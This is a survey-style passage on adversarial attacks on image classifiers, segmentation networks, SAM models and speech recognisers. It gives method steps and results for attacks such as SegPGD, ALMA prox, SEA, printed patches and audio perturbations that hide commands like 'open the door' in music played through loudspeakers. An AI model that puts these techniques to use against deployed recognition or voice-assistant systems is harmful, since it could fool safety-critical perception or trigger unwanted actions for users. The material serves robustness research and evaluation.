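Suppose a label has probability p under the noise, and p is above one half. Then no perturbation with an L2 length below

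R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can change the most common label. Φ⁻¹(p) is the point below which a standard normal variable falls with probability p. With σ = 0.25, a p of 0.9 gives R = 0.32, and a p of 0.99 gives R = 0.58.

The proof works because δ only shifts the centre of the noise. If δ is short compared with σ, the noisy copies of the original and altered images have nearly the same distribution. For any network and any attack, the label's probability falls at worst from p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖₂/σ), which stays above one half until ‖δ‖₂ reaches R.

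The defender can only estimate p by sampling, so classifying one image with this guarantee takes hundreds or thousands of runs, and the estimate still has a small chance of being wrong. If 1,000 noisy copies all get the same label, the defender can be 99.9% confident only that p is at least 0.993, which limits the radius R to about 2.5σ. A larger σ gives a larger radius but makes the images harder to recognise, which lowers accuracy.

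The guarantee is also for L2 distance, and it becomes much weaker when converted to L∞. Changing every value of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives an L2 length of 1.74. With noise of σ = 0.5, half the brightness range, smoothing could guarantee the label against such a change only if about 99.97% of the noisy copies got the same label.

### The best figures so far

In April 2026, the top CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench had 73.71% robust accuracy under AutoAttack at an L∞ bound of 8/255 and 93.68% accuracy on unaltered images. The model comes from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024), so the record had stood for about two years.

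The best figure for ImageNet is less certain. *VanillaBench* (July 2026) reports robust accuracies of 26–64% under AutoAttack at 4/255, for models with 50–84% accuracy on unaltered images. But its range for CIFAR-10 also ends at 64%, well below the leaderboard's best, so it may also have left out the strongest ImageNet models. Wang (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, reports beating the previous ImageNet record for L∞ by 11.4% with a very large network trained on DataComp-1B, a huge collection of web images. The leaderboard's best was then just under 60%, so if the 11.4% means percentage points above that score, the new score would be about 71%.

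Robust models are still less accurate than ordinary models on unaltered images. *VanillaBench* found this on CIFAR-10 for every robust model, compared with an ordinary model of matching architecture. Where the architectures matched directly, the gap was 4.8 to 7.8 percentage points.

### More computing, more data, and people

Bartoldson and colleagues wanted to know whether larger networks and more data would eventually solve the problem on CIFAR-10. The dataset itself is small, so they trained on synthetic images from generative models. They varied the number of parameters N from 6 million to 316 million, the number of training images D from 5 million to 100 million, and the quality of the images. They then fitted a formula for the loss on attacked test images, which for perfect synthetic data reduces to

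loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

The fit determines the constants A, B, α, β and E. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow, but E remains.

The fit showed that earlier researchers had used networks too large for their datasets. The previous record holder had 267 million parameters. A network with 79 million parameters, trained with the same amount of computation, reached 71.59% robust accuracy, about one point more. The 73.71% record came from a bigger network and more training on a mixture that included 300 million synthetic images.

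The same formula predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90%. Even with unlimited perfect data, reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 modern graphics cards, compared with a little over 10²¹ operations for the record model. The details of an extrapolation across nine orders of magnitude are unreliable, but scaling up alone looks very unlikely to solve the problem. The experiments also covered only one family of networks, and a better training method could change the curve.

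To find out where the remaining 10% came from, three members of the research team classified the 2,629 attacked test images that the record model got wrong. Their accuracy on these images was about 25% lower than on the unaltered versions. Assuming they would have classified all the other images correctly, their average over the full test set would be 90.46%, close to the predicted ceiling.

The attack seems to have changed the correct label of many of these images. Bartoldson and colleagues judged 727 of them invalid, because the original object was no longer recognisable or the image now seemed to show something else. In 39% of the invalid images, the network and most of the people chose the same wrong label. A bound of 8/255 therefore doesn't always preserve the label on such small images, at least when the attack targets a robust network. Without the invalid images, the model's robust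 accuracy rises to 79.49% and the human estimate to 96.46%.

The human figures overstate human robustness, because the attacks targeted the network and nobody searched for the perturbations that would most confuse a person. The sample was also very small, at three researchers from the same team. Still, a gap of about 17 points on the valid images means faulty labels explain only part of the network's errors.

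Rando, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, call robustness to small perturbations a "toy" problem, but say that progress on it has been slow and that weak evaluations have often held it back. They use this as a warning about language models, where even defining a successful attack is harder. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of tiny images in ten classes, the best model still fails under attack on more than a quarter of the images after years of work, which supports their view of progress on image classifiers.

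### Does anyone attack this way?

Many practitioners doubt that adversarial examples matter to them. *Ares* (2022) cites a survey in which most organisations knew about the problem but lacked tools to deal with it, and respondents said the subject "looks futuristic". It attributes this partly to the usual threat model, which it considers unmotivating. That model assumes an attacker with full access to the weights and control over every pixel, which is unusual.

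Other critics object to the test itself. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argues that AutoAttack at 8/255 changes images so much that even simple detectors catch nearly all the altered images, so the attacks would rarely succeed in practice. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) uses weaker attacks to compare models, partly because AutoAttack reduced nearly all undefended models to below 10% accuracy.

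The argument from detection is weak because AutoAttack isn't designed to evade detectors, and Carlini and Wagner showed in 2017 that an attack designed with a particular detector in mind can easily evade it. A better objection is that such attackers are rare. Carlini and colleagues reply that security is only one reason to study robustness. A network can outperform people on ordinary images and still do no better than random guessing after the images are changed slightly, which suggests that it makes decisions very differently from a person. They therefore treat robustness as a measure of progress separate from accuracy.

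That is a good reason for researchers to keep working on the problem, but not for every company to use a robust model. For a program that sorts holiday photographs, which nobody has any reason to attack, losing five points of ordinary accuracy is probably a bad trade. A filter for banned images is different, because the people who want to get past it can choose every pixel they upload.

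## 2018–2026: measuring and improving the robustness of segmentation

In *Proximal Splitting Adversarial Attack for Semantic Segmentation*, Rony, Pesquet and Ben Ayed (2022) point out that networks in Arnab and colleagues' 2017 tests kept a mean IoU of about 50% when an attacker could change each pixel value by one brightness level. Their own attack reduced a similar network's mean IoU to 2.1% with about half that change. The earlier tests had overestimated the networks' robustness because the attacks used most of each step on pixels that were already misclassified.

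### Why a summed loss misses pixels

Metzen and colleagues had already encountered this problem in targeted attacks. It is worse in untargeted attacks, where, as Croce and colleagues point out, a pixel's influence on the summed cross-entropy grows as its prediction becomes more wrong. If the correct class has probability p at a pixel, the loss there rises at a rate of 1 − p as that class's logit falls.

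Suppose 900 pixels are already wrong, with p = 0.01, and 100 are still right, with p = 0.9. The wrong pixels have a combined rate of 891 and the right ones 10, so almost the whole step goes into making wrong pixels more wrong. This does no harm when attacking an image classifier, because there is only one label and the attack has succeeded once that label is wrong.

DAG avoided this by ignoring pixels the network already misclassified, but its published version stops only when every pixel is misclassified. On Cityscapes that rarely happens even after hundreds of steps, according to Rony and colleagues, and the code released for DAG stops at 99% instead. In a Cityscapes image of 2048 × 1024 pixels, the last 1% is about 21,000 pixels. An attack that must change those too has to keep enlarging the perturbation, which makes the network look more robust than it is.

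### Weights that change during the attack

Gu, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *SegPGD*, kept PGD but split its loss into two parts:

loss = (1 − λ)/n · Σ Lᵢ over correct pixels + λ/n · Σ Lᵢ over wrong pixels, with λ = (t − 1)/(2T)

Lᵢ is the cross-entropy at pixel i, n the number of pixels, t the current step and T the total number of steps. In a 100-step attack, λ is 0 at the first step, 0.25 at step 51 and 0.495 at the last. The attack therefore starts with the pixels that are still classified correctly and ends by weighting correct and misclassified pixels almost equally. Keeping λ at 0 throughout, which is roughly DAG's rule, worked less well because misclassified pixels that the attack ignores can become correct again.

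The number of steps matters at least as much. Gu and colleagues tested PSPNet on Cityscapes at ε = 8/255 after several kinds of adversarial training. These are the mean IoU figures under PGD, in per cent:

| Attack used in training | 10 steps | 20 steps | 40 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 3 steps | 28.8 | 17.3 | 9.3 | 4.0 |
| SegPGD, 3 steps | 33.5 | 25.2 | 19.2 | 13.0 |
| PGD, 7 steps | 26.0 | 24.8 | 23.9 | 22.8 |
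| SegPGD, 7 steps | 27.1 | 25.6 | 24.3 | 23.1 |

A ten-step test ranks the networks incorrectly. The two trained on three-step attacks appear most robust after 10 steps but are clearly the least robust after 100. Training with SegPGD instead of PGD helped considerably when the training attacks had three steps, but with seven steps the advantage was only 0.3 points.

### Searching for the smallest perturbation

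Rony and colleagues looked for the smallest L∞ change that makes 99% of the pixels wrong. The Carlini-Wagner attack's binary search for a single constant c isn't practical with two million pixels that each need a different constant. Their attack, ALMA prox, gives every pixel its own weight, raising it while the pixel is right and lowering it once the pixel is wrong. The penalty for a pixel depends on

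d = (z_y − max{zₖ : k ≠ y}) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎)

where z_y is the correct class's logit, and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest logits. A negative d means that the pixel is wrong. Multiplying all the logits by 100 leaves d unchanged, so large logits like those from defensive distillation don't affect it. As the attack proceeds, it also drops the most stubborn pixels from the penalty, up to 1% of the total.

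Each round then has two parts, with a step size s:

1. Take a gradient step that lowers the weighted penalties, ignoring the size of the perturbation. Call the result δ′.
2. Replace δ′ with the valid perturbation p that minimises ½‖p − δ′‖₂² + s·‖p‖∞.

This is proximal splitting, which uses a gradient for the smooth part of the problem and an exact calculation for the part without a useful gradient. In the simplest case, step 2 reduces every change above some level β to β, which is set so that the reductions add up to s. If two pixels have changed by 0.50 and 0.49 and s is 0.09, step 2 reduces both changes to 0.45. Carlini and Wagner had needed a series of falling thresholds to stop the largest change from alternating between such pixels.

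The table gives the median perturbation in brightness levels. A value of 255 means that the attack failed on at least half the images:

| Attack | VOC, DeepLabV3+ | Cityscapes, DeepLabV3+ | Cityscapes, SegFormer |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, cross-entropy | 80.1 | 255 | 255 |
| PGD, loss based on d | 7.2 | 17.8 | 84.2 |
| DAG | 5.7 | 6.3 | 8.8 |
| ALMA prox | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.33 |

On these networks, DAG needed changes about 18 to 27 times as large as those ALMA prox needed. ALMA prox also made the two Cityscapes networks output a chosen street scene, with median changes of 1.15 and 0.65 levels.

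The untargeted figures are better evidence of how sensitive the networks are than of what an attacker could do. A change of 0.3 levels would be rounded away in an ordinary image file, and Rony and colleagues acknowledge that their attack doesn't produce valid 8-bit images.

### Three attacks in one test

Croce and colleagues returned to a fixed ε and built the Segmentation Ensemble Attack, or SEA, from three losses.

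One is masked cross-entropy, which counts only the pixels that are still right. The second also divides each pixel's loss by the number of pixels of its class in the training data, so that rare classes count as much as common ones. It is aimed at mean IoU, which depends on all the test images together and so can't be attacked directly one image at a time. But a class's IoU can never exceed its accuracy:

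TP / (TP + FP + FN) ≤ TP / (TP + FN)

TP, FP and FN are the true positives, false positives and false negatives. The average class accuracy is therefore an upper limit on mean IoU. Because this accuracy is a sum over images, an attack can lower it image by image.

The third loss is the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the predicted probabilities q and the correct answer e, which has probability 1 for the right class:

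JS = ½·KL(q‖m) + ½·KL(e‖m), with m = (q + e)/2

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. The attack depends on how quickly JS changes with the correct class's logit. The rate is about 0.034 when that class has a probability of 0.9, 0.137 at 0.5, 0.023 at 0.01 and 0.003 at 0.001. Pixels near the decision boundary therefore influence the attack most, while pixels already misclassified with high confidence have little influence, so the attack doesn't need a mask to exclude them.

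The attack runs for 300 steps on each loss. The first 90 steps allow perturbations of up to 2ε, the next 90 up to 1.5ε and the last 120 up to ε. Each time the limit drops, the attack cuts the perturbation back to the new limit. Croce and colleagues found that this worked better than more steps or fresh starting points at a constant ε.

They then compared SEA with SegPGD and with CosPGD, which gives less weight to pixels that are confidently wrong. Both networks in the table are UPerNets built on ConvNeXt-T, a modern convolutional classifier, and trained on PASCAL VOC. The figures are pixel accuracy and mean IoU, in per cent:

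| Training | ε | CosPGD | SegPGD | SEA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1/255 | 17.2, 8.1 | 12.9, 4.2 | 4.9, 0.6 |
| Adversarial | 4/255 | 89.0, 65.6 | 88.7, 64.8 | 88.6, 64.9 |
| Adversarial | 8/255 | 77.8, 47.3 | 74.2, 41.4 | 71.7, 34.6 |
| Adversarial | 12/255 | 56.6, 26.4 | 45.3, 15.8 | 28.1, 5.5 |

The comparison somewhat favours SEA, because it runs three 300-step attacks and the others run one. But masked cross-entropy alone, also run for 300 steps, lowered the figures at 12/255 to 31.5% and 10.3%. At 4/255 the choice of attack hardly mattered.

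ALMA prox did surprisingly badly on the adversarially trained network. In 77% of 160 test images, it failed to make the network misclassify 99% of pixels with changes of up to 32/255, while masked cross-entropy succeeded on all 160. Evidently, an attack that does very well on ordinary networks can be a poor test of a robust one. Halmosi and colleagues therefore ran ten attacks on every image and kept the most damaging result. No single attack was best on all their networks.

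### Robustness claims that fell

Xu, Zhao and Jia (2020) made the first serious attempt at adversarial training for segmentation in *Dynamic Divide-and-Conquer Adversarial Training for Robust Semantic Segmentation*. Their method, DDC-AT, adds branches to the network during training to treat pixels differently according to how they respond to perturbations. They reported satisfactory results under white-box and black-box attacks.

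Stronger attacks later undermined this claim. On VOC, Gu and colleagues found that a DDC-AT network's mean IoU fell from 28.5% under 10 steps of PGD to 10.5% under 100. Rony and colleagues needed a median change of 0.78 brightness levels to make it misclassify 99% of pixels. Under SEA at 2/255, a quarter of the usual bound, the network labelled 0.2% of pixels correctly.

Networks trained with SegPGD did no better. The original networks weren't public, so Halmosi and colleagues trained new ones with the published code. Under the ten attacks at 8/255, the new networks' pixel accuracy was below 0.2% on both VOC and Cityscapes. Gu and colleagues had reported 13–23% mean IoU on Cityscapes, and the drop is too large to attribute to small differences in training between the original and new networks.

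Both methods fill half of every training batch with unaltered images. When Halmosi and colleagues used only adversarial images, the models gained some robustness but performed much worse on unaltered images. A PSPNet trained this way with SegPGD on Cityscapes had a pixel accuracy of 69.8% under attack. On unaltered images, its pixel accuracy was 83.3%, compared with 93.1% after ordinary training, and its mean IoU was 31.2%, compared with 66.3%.

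On VOC, the same training gave 46.2% pixel accuracy under attack, below the roughly 74% that labelling every pixel as background would score. On the objects alone, accuracy under attack was 9.1%.

### Starting from a robust classifier

A segmentation network normally starts from a classifier trained on ImageNet. Croce and colleagues started from one that had already been adversarially trained, then continued adversarial training on the segmentation task with PGD and ordinary cross-entropy at ε = 4/255, using only adversarial images.

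Training with k attack steps costs about k + 1 times as much as ordinary training, so the table gives the cost in ordinary passes through the data. The other figures are pixel accuracy and mean IoU for the UPerNet on VOC, under SEA where there is an attack:

| Starting classifier | PGD steps | Cost | Unaltered | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2 | 150 | 93.4, 77.4 | 2.6, 0.1 | 0.0, 0.0 |
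| Robust | 2 | 150 | 92.9, 75.9 | 86.7, 60.8 | 50.2, 21.0 |
| Ordinary | 2 | 900 | 93.1, 76.3 | 86.5, 59.6 | 44.1, 16.6 |
| Ordinary | 5 | 300 | 91.9, 73.1 | 86.7, 59.0 | 65.3, 28.2 |
| Robust | 5 | 300 | 92.7, 75.2 | 88.6, 64.9 | 71.7, 34.6 |
| Ordinary | 5 | 1,800 | 92.8, 75.5 | 88.6, 64.8 | 71.5, 35.1 |

With two steps and a short training run, the starting classifier made the difference between a robust network and one with almost no robustness. Longer training from an ordinary classifier eventually got to much the same place, at six times the cost. (The cost leaves out training the robust classifier, but anyone can download one.)

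On unaltered images, the best segmentation networks lost less than one percentage point of pixel accuracy, even though the robust classifier was 72.7% accurate on ImageNet, compared with 80.9% for the ordinary one.

ADE20K, a dataset with 150 classes plus background, was much harder. The robust UPerNet had 70.5% pixel accuracy and 31.7% mean IoU on unaltered images, compared with 75.5% and 41.1% after ordinary training. Under attack, its scores fell to 55.5% and 17.2% with perturbations of up to 4/255, and to 26.4% and 4.9% with perturbations of up to 8/255.

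Halmosi and colleagues then tested the robust VOC network with their ten attacks. Its mean IoU at 8/255 was 32.8%, close to the original measurement with SEA. But when they calculated mean IoU for each image separately and averaged the results, the attacks reduced it from 74.1% on unaltered images to 13.2%.

The standard measure computes a class's intersection over union (IoU) from the pixels of all images pooled together. Suppose one photograph has a bird of 10,000 pixels, which the network finds, and another has a bird of 100 pixels, which it misses. With no other errors, the pooled IoU for birds is 99%, while the average over the two images is 50%. Halmosi and colleagues conclude that the network is robust on large objects but not on small ones, and their pictures of birds missing from the network's output support this. However, the image-wise average can exaggerate errors. Under their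 formula, a few stray pixels labelled "sheep" in a picture without sheep give that class an IoU of 0 for that picture.

Unlike AutoAttack, SEA has no black-box attack, so Croce and colleagues warn that it may overestimate the robustness of a defence that relies on gradient masking.

In *Erosion Attack for Adversarial Training to Enhance Semantic Segmentation Robustness*, Song, Zhou and colleagues (2026) first attack the pixels that the model classifies with the least confidence, then spread the perturbation to those it classifies more confidently. They report that training against this attack improves robustness more than existing methods do.

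Most segmentation networks get no such training. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) tested 76 of them with PGD, SegPGD and CosPGD, and almost all failed completely at an L∞ bound of 8/255. Under L2 attacks, networks that were more accurate on unaltered images also tended to be more robust. The benchmark uses only 20 attack steps, which is enough to show that a network fails, but Gu and colleagues' results show that a network that seems to survive 20 steps may not be robust.

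### Patches in the street

All these attacks change every pixel of the digital image. To fool a passing car, an attacker has to put something in the scene instead. *Cross-Model Transferability of Adversarial Patches in Real-time Segmentation for Autonomous Driving* (2025) notes that noise made for one image stops working when the angle or the light changes. A patch is a visible pattern that covers only a small area and that an attacker can print and put up.

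The patch can change labels outside its own area, but only at pixels whose receptive fields include part of it. In Shelhamer and colleagues' base network, which has 404-pixel receptive fields, it can affect labels at most about 200 pixels from its edge, or a fifth of the width of a 1024-pixel image. No patch can hide a pedestrian farther away than that in the image from this network.

Nesti and colleagues designed adversarial patches for billboards in driving scenes. They used the CARLA driving simulator and expectation over transformations to make the patches work from different viewpoints. Accounts of the results differ. *Adversarial Patch Attacks and Defences in Vision-Based Tasks* (2022) reports that these patches were more robust than ordinary ones in both the simulator and real scenes, but that segmentation networks were harder to corrupt than classifiers or detectors. *A Survey on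 Physical Adversarial Attack in Computer Vision* (2022) reports that a 1 × 2 metre printed poster hid the target object. Both accounts could be true if the poster worked in a particular scene but accuracy fell only modestly overall. That would be weaker evidence of a practical attack than the second survey suggests.

*On the Feasibility and Generality of Patch-based Adversarial Attacks on Semantic Segmentation* (2022) describes a simpler experiment, in which a patch was optimised on simulated images to make the network mistake a cylinder for a cube. The patch had the same effect when printed and stuck on a real cylinder. However, it was on the object itself and the scene contained only simple shapes, so the result is little evidence of whether a patch across the street could hide a person.

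### When the output has no class names

The Segment Anything Model (SAM) takes an image and a prompt, such as a point or a box, and returns a mask of the object there. The mask has no class label, so an attack succeeds if the mask itself is wrong. For example, a click on a pedestrian might return an empty mask or a mask of a piece of pavement. One can measure the damage by how much the mask for the attacked image overlaps the mask for the original.

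Someone attacking SAM may not know where the user will click, and a perturbation made for one prompt may fail for another. *Vanish into Thin Air* (2025) describes several attacks. Attack-SAM applies PGD to a single pair of image and prompt. UAD needs no prompt because it disrupts the features that SAM computes from the image. DarkSAM uses one universal perturbation to stop SAM from segmenting objects in many different images. These attacks don't carry over directly to SAM2, which works on video and keeps a memory of earlier frames.

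SAM3 again lets users specify objects by name. A user types a phrase, and the model looks for everything in the image that fits it. According to *Universal Concept Disruption for SAM3 Image Segmentation* (2026), the model has a "presence token" that determines whether the concept is in the image, and all the masks depend on it. This makes the attack much easier, because the perturbation only has to lower one score, almost as in an attack on a classifier, rather than change hundreds of thousands of pixel decisions.

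*Universal Cross-Prompt Adversarial Attacks on Promptable Concept Segmentation* (2026) lowers such scores for the whole image and for individual objects. It finds the prompts that are hardest to attack and optimises the perturbation against them, so that easier prompts should fail too. For video, it also corrupts the model's memory of earlier frames. The paper reports that a single perturbation works on frames from different videos, whether the prompt is a point, a box or text. SAM3 then returns an empty answer, which is hard to recognise as an error because it is also the correct answer when the object is absent.

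## 2018–2026: making audio attacks inaudible and playable through a loudspeaker

In 2018, Carlini and Wagner could make DeepSpeech transcribe any phrase, but they measured the loudness of the added noise by comparing its peak with the original recording's, which reflects little of what people hear. DeepSpeech also stopped transcribing the target phrase when the recording was played through a loudspeaker. Later researchers had some success with each problem separately, but attacks that work through a loudspeaker have mostly been easier to hear than those that don't.

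### Average power instead of peaks

Most later papers report the signal-to-noise ratio, or SNR:

SNR = 10·log₁₀(Pₓ / P_δ)

Pₓ is the average of the squared samples in the recording, and P_δ is the same average for the perturbation. At 20 dB the perturbation has 1% of the recording's power, and at 0 dB the two have equal power. A higher SNR means a quieter perturbation, the reverse of Carlini and Wagner's scale.

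The two measures can rank a pair of perturbations in opposite order. In one second of audio (16,000 samples) with a peak of 1 and an average power of 0.01, a hiss that changes every sample by 0.01 has a peak distortion of −40 dB and an SNR of 20 dB. A click that changes one sample by 0.1 has a peak distortion of −20 dB and an SNR of 42 dB, so it is louder than the hiss by peak distortion but much quieter by SNR.

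Xie, Cullen and colleagues (2026), in *Hearing the Unspoken*, prefer SNR because the ear responds to energy rather than to the size of individual samples. But SNR averages over the whole recording and all frequencies, so, like the peak measure, it doesn't show when the noise occurs or at which frequencies.

### Hiding noise under louder sounds

A loud sound can make a quieter one inaudible if the two are close in frequency (frequency masking) or in time (temporal masking). Even in silence, people can't hear a tone below a certain level, which depends on the tone's frequency. A 60 dB tone at 1,000 Hz raises that level for nearby frequencies. The masking threshold combines these effects into one audibility limit for each frequency in each short stretch of a recording.

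MP3 compression uses such thresholds to decide which parts of a recording it can discard. Schönherr, Kohls and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding*, used them to decide where to add a perturbation. They attacked Kaldi, a toolkit in which a neural network scores the possible speech sounds in each frame and a separate search turns the scores into words. Their white-box attack works as follows:

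1. Find the timing of the target phrase that best fits the original recording. Kaldi accepts the same words at different speeds, so the attacker can choose the timing that needs the least change.
2. From the original recording, compute the threshold H(t, k) for every frame t and frequency k.
3. At each gradient step, measure the level D(t, k) of the change so far and compute the room left, H − D + λ, in decibels. The constant λ sets how far the attack may exceed the threshold.
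4. Replace negative values with zero, rescale the rest to between 0 and 1, and multiply the gradient by them. A frequency with plenty of room changes quickly, and one that has reached its limit gets no further push.

Another factor, based on H alone, gives more weight to frequencies with high thresholds. None of this is a strict limit, because changing one frequency also alters neighbouring frequencies.

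The thresholds made the attack harder. With 500 steps, Kaldi's transcripts had a word error rate, measured against the target phrase, of 1.43% without the thresholds and 64.29% with λ = 20. Choosing the best timing lowered the latter to 36.43%. When Schönherr and colleagues allowed up to 5,000 steps, they succeeded in 98 of 100 attempts on speech with λ = 40 and in 91 of 100 on music with λ = 0. The "up to 98%" in their abstract therefore comes from a setting that lets the perturbation go well above the threshold.

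They ran two listening tests, both with headphones in a soundproofed room. In the first, 22 people typed what they heard in 21 recordings. None were native English speakers, and their word error rate was 12.59% on the originals and 12.61% on the altered versions. Nobody heard the hidden phrase or recognised any speech when the perturbation was played on its own.

In the second test, 30 people rated sound quality against the original, and the researchers excluded three who failed the built-in checks. The other 27 rated the examples made with thresholds clearly above those made without, but usually rated the original higher than both. The altered versions often scored about as well as the original only for one recording of birdsong. Listeners could not understand the hidden command, but those who could compare the versions could often tell that something had changed.

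### Turning the threshold into a loss

Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*, put the threshold into the attacker's loss instead. Their target was Lingvo, a Google system in which one network encodes the sound and another writes out the transcript. They used frequency masking only. For each window of 2,048 samples, about an eighth of a second, they found the peaks in the spectrum strong enough to mask other sounds and combined their effects into a threshold θ(k). The penalty is the average excess over that threshold:

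average over k of max(p(k) − θ(k), 0)

Here p(k) is the perturbation's level at frequency k. If the perturbation has levels of 20, 35 and 50 dB at three frequencies and the thresholds are 30, 30 and 45 dB, the excesses are 0, 5 and 5 dB and the penalty is about 3.3. A level below its threshold adds nothing to the penalty, however high it is in absolute terms.

Minimising this penalty from the start didn't work well, because it is hard to push a large perturbation under the threshold while also fooling the network. Qin and colleagues therefore split the attack into two stages:

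1. Ignore hearing. Take small gradient-sign steps under an L∞ limit until Lingvo outputs the target phrase, then reduce the limit gradually, as Carlini and Wagner had done.
2. Remove the L∞ limit and minimise the network's loss plus α times the masking penalty. α starts at about 0.05. Every 20 steps, raise it if the attack is succeeding. Every 50 steps, lower it if the attack is failing.

The attack made Lingvo output the exact target sentence for all 1,000 recordings. Without the attack, Lingvo transcribed only 58.6% of the recordings without a mistake.

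Qin and colleagues recruited 80 people online and removed three who got obvious control questions wrong. Each person did one of three experiments, with 20 tasks. The researchers also made examples with Carlini and Wagner's method for comparison:

| Question | Unaltered audio | Carlini and Wagner's method | With masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does this recording contain any noise? (yes) | 19% | 66% | 23% |
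| Which of these two is the original? (correct) | – | 82% | 66% |
| Are these two identical? (yes) | 85% | 24% | 76% |

The first row is closest to a real attack, since a victim has no original to compare with, and the difference in that row between 19% and 23% was not statistically significant. The second row shows that the changes were not completely inaudible, because guessing would give 50%. The middle column also provides the listening test missing from the 2018 paper, and the results are evidence against the claim that those perturbations were nearly inaudible, at least on this system.

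*Disappeared Command* (2022) combines both kinds of masking in a targeted attack meant for playback.

### From loudspeaker to microphone

All the examples so far went into the recogniser as files. A loudspeaker reproduces some frequencies better than others and adds electronic noise. In a room, the sound reaches the microphone directly and again slightly later, after bouncing off walls and furniture. The microphone then filters out some frequencies and adds more noise.

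Engineers describe a room's echoes by its impulse response, which is what a microphone picks up after a very short click. If the response is the click followed 10 milliseconds later by an echo at half strength, then at 16,000 samples a second any sound x will arrive as

yₜ = xₜ + 0.5·xₜ₋₁₆₀

Real responses contain thousands of such terms, but the calculation, called convolution, is the same. Convolution has a gradient, so an attacker can optimise through it.

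Since the attacker doesn't know the room in advance, the attack uses expectation over transformations, this time with random rooms as well as random noise:

minimise the average over h and w of loss(h ∗ (x + δ) + w, t)

Here h is a random impulse response, ∗ is convolution, w is random background noise and t is the target phrase.

### Results in simulated rooms

Qin and colleagues generated impulse responses with a simulator that takes the size of the room, the positions of the loudspeaker and the microphone, and how long echoes last. They used 100 recordings, 1,000 random rooms to make the examples, and another 100 rooms to test them.

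They first looked for a perturbation that worked in one random room. Then they raised the L∞ limit somewhat and required success in a set of random rooms. Finally, they added the masking penalty, computing its threshold from the original recording, without echoes. A room strengthens or weakens each frequency by about the same factor in the recording and in the perturbation, so noise hidden before playback should stay roughly hidden afterwards.

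Neither Carlini and Wagner's examples nor the quiet ones from the two-stage attack worked in the simulated rooms. The examples optimised over such rooms succeeded 63% of the time, or 65% with a looser limit. Adding the masking penalty lowered this to about 50%. That figure seems to cover only the 81% of examples that stayed robust through the last stage. If so, the rate over all examples could be as low as 40%.

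These examples were also easy to hear, although masking helped. In a repeat of the listening tests, 83% of answers reported noise in the examples made with both methods, compared with 6% for clean audio and 100% for examples designed to withstand room acoustics but made without masking. People picked out the original 89% of the time. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that the examples did not fully work when played in a real room.

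### Results in real rooms

Two groups had already tested playback with real equipment in 2018. Yakura and Sakuma (2018), in *Robust Audio Adversarial Example for a Physical Attack*, attacked DeepSpeech with white-box access. They limited the perturbation to 1,000–4,000 Hz, a range that ordinary loudspeakers and microphones handle well. They optimised it over 615 impulse responses recorded in real places, with random noise added.

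Yakura and Sakuma hid the phrases "hello world", "open the door" and "ok google" in four-second clips of a Bach cello suite and a pop song by Owl City. They played the clips in a meeting room through a small JBL loudspeaker about half a metre from the microphone. Separately, they broadcast the clips by FM to a portable radio in the same room. For each of the six pairings of phrase and music, they found an example that DeepSpeech transcribed as the hidden phrase in all ten playbacks from the loudspeaker and all ten from the radio.

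That 100% is generous. For each combination, they played 500 intermediate versions ten times each, which took over 18 hours, and reported the quietest version that never failed. An attacker who can't test versions in the victim's room should expect a lower rate. The test was also narrow, covering three short phrases in one room at half a metre.

The SNR of these examples ranged from 0.2 dB for "ok google" in the cello suite, where the perturbation was nearly as powerful as the music, to 13.4 dB for "open the door" in the song. Every phrase needed less noise in the song than in the cello suite, probably because the singing already contains some of the phrase's sounds. If the attacker accepted success in only half the playbacks, the SNR rose to between 4.2 and 14.6 dB.

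Yakura and Sakuma also used the phrase "hello world" to test which parts of the method mattered. The only partial combination that worked was the frequency limit plus random noise, without room impulse responses, but it lowered the SNR from 9.3 to −4.2 dB for Bach and from 11.8 to −3.8 dB for the song. Including the impulse responses therefore reduced the power of the perturbation by a factor of more than 20.

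Yakura and Sakuma played each example to 25 people online. Depending on the example, between 32% and 56% heard something abnormal, with comments such as "The music seemed a bit fuzzy", but nobody heard the hidden phrase. Even with a list of eight phrases to choose from, at most two of the 25 picked the right one. Yakura and Sakuma call the examples "almost unnoticeable", which is accurate for the hidden phrases but not for the noise.

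The other study, *CommanderSong* (2018) by Xuejing Yuan's group, hid longer commands in songs to attack Kaldi. The group changed the song until Kaldi's top prediction for each frame matched the sequence of speech sounds in a spoken command. They also shortened the command's sounds, as in the hidden commands of 2016. To make the attack work through a loudspeaker, they added random noise during the optimisation but did not simulate echoes.

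They played the songs in a large meeting room from 1.5 metres away, recorded them with an iPhone 6S and sent the recordings to Kaldi:

| Loudspeaker | Credit card payment command | Phone call command |
|---|---|---|
| JBL portable | 90% | 96% |
| ASUS laptop | 82% | 60% |
| SENMATE broadcast equipment | 72% | 70% |

These percentages seem to measure correct words rather than whole commands, as in the group's tests on files. The credit card command has ten words, so 90% could mean that one word was wrong every time.

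The perturbations were also loud. The SNR was 14 to 18.6 dB for songs fed in as files but only 1.3 to 1.7 dB for songs meant for playback, where the perturbation had around 70% of the song's power. In a survey of 204 people, 15% to 28% noticed something abnormal in the file versions, depending on the type of music, and about 65% did in the playback versions. Most of those who noticed noise thought it came from the loudspeaker or the radio, and nobody identified a word of any command. *Perceptual Based Adversarial Audio Attacks* (2019) attributes the audible distortion in an earlier music-based attack to the attack's lack of any model of hearing.

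When Yuan's group used silence instead of a song, the result sounded much like the command itself. A perturbation made for a song failed when played without it. The song therefore both masks the perturbation and supplies some of the sounds that the recogniser transcribes as the command.

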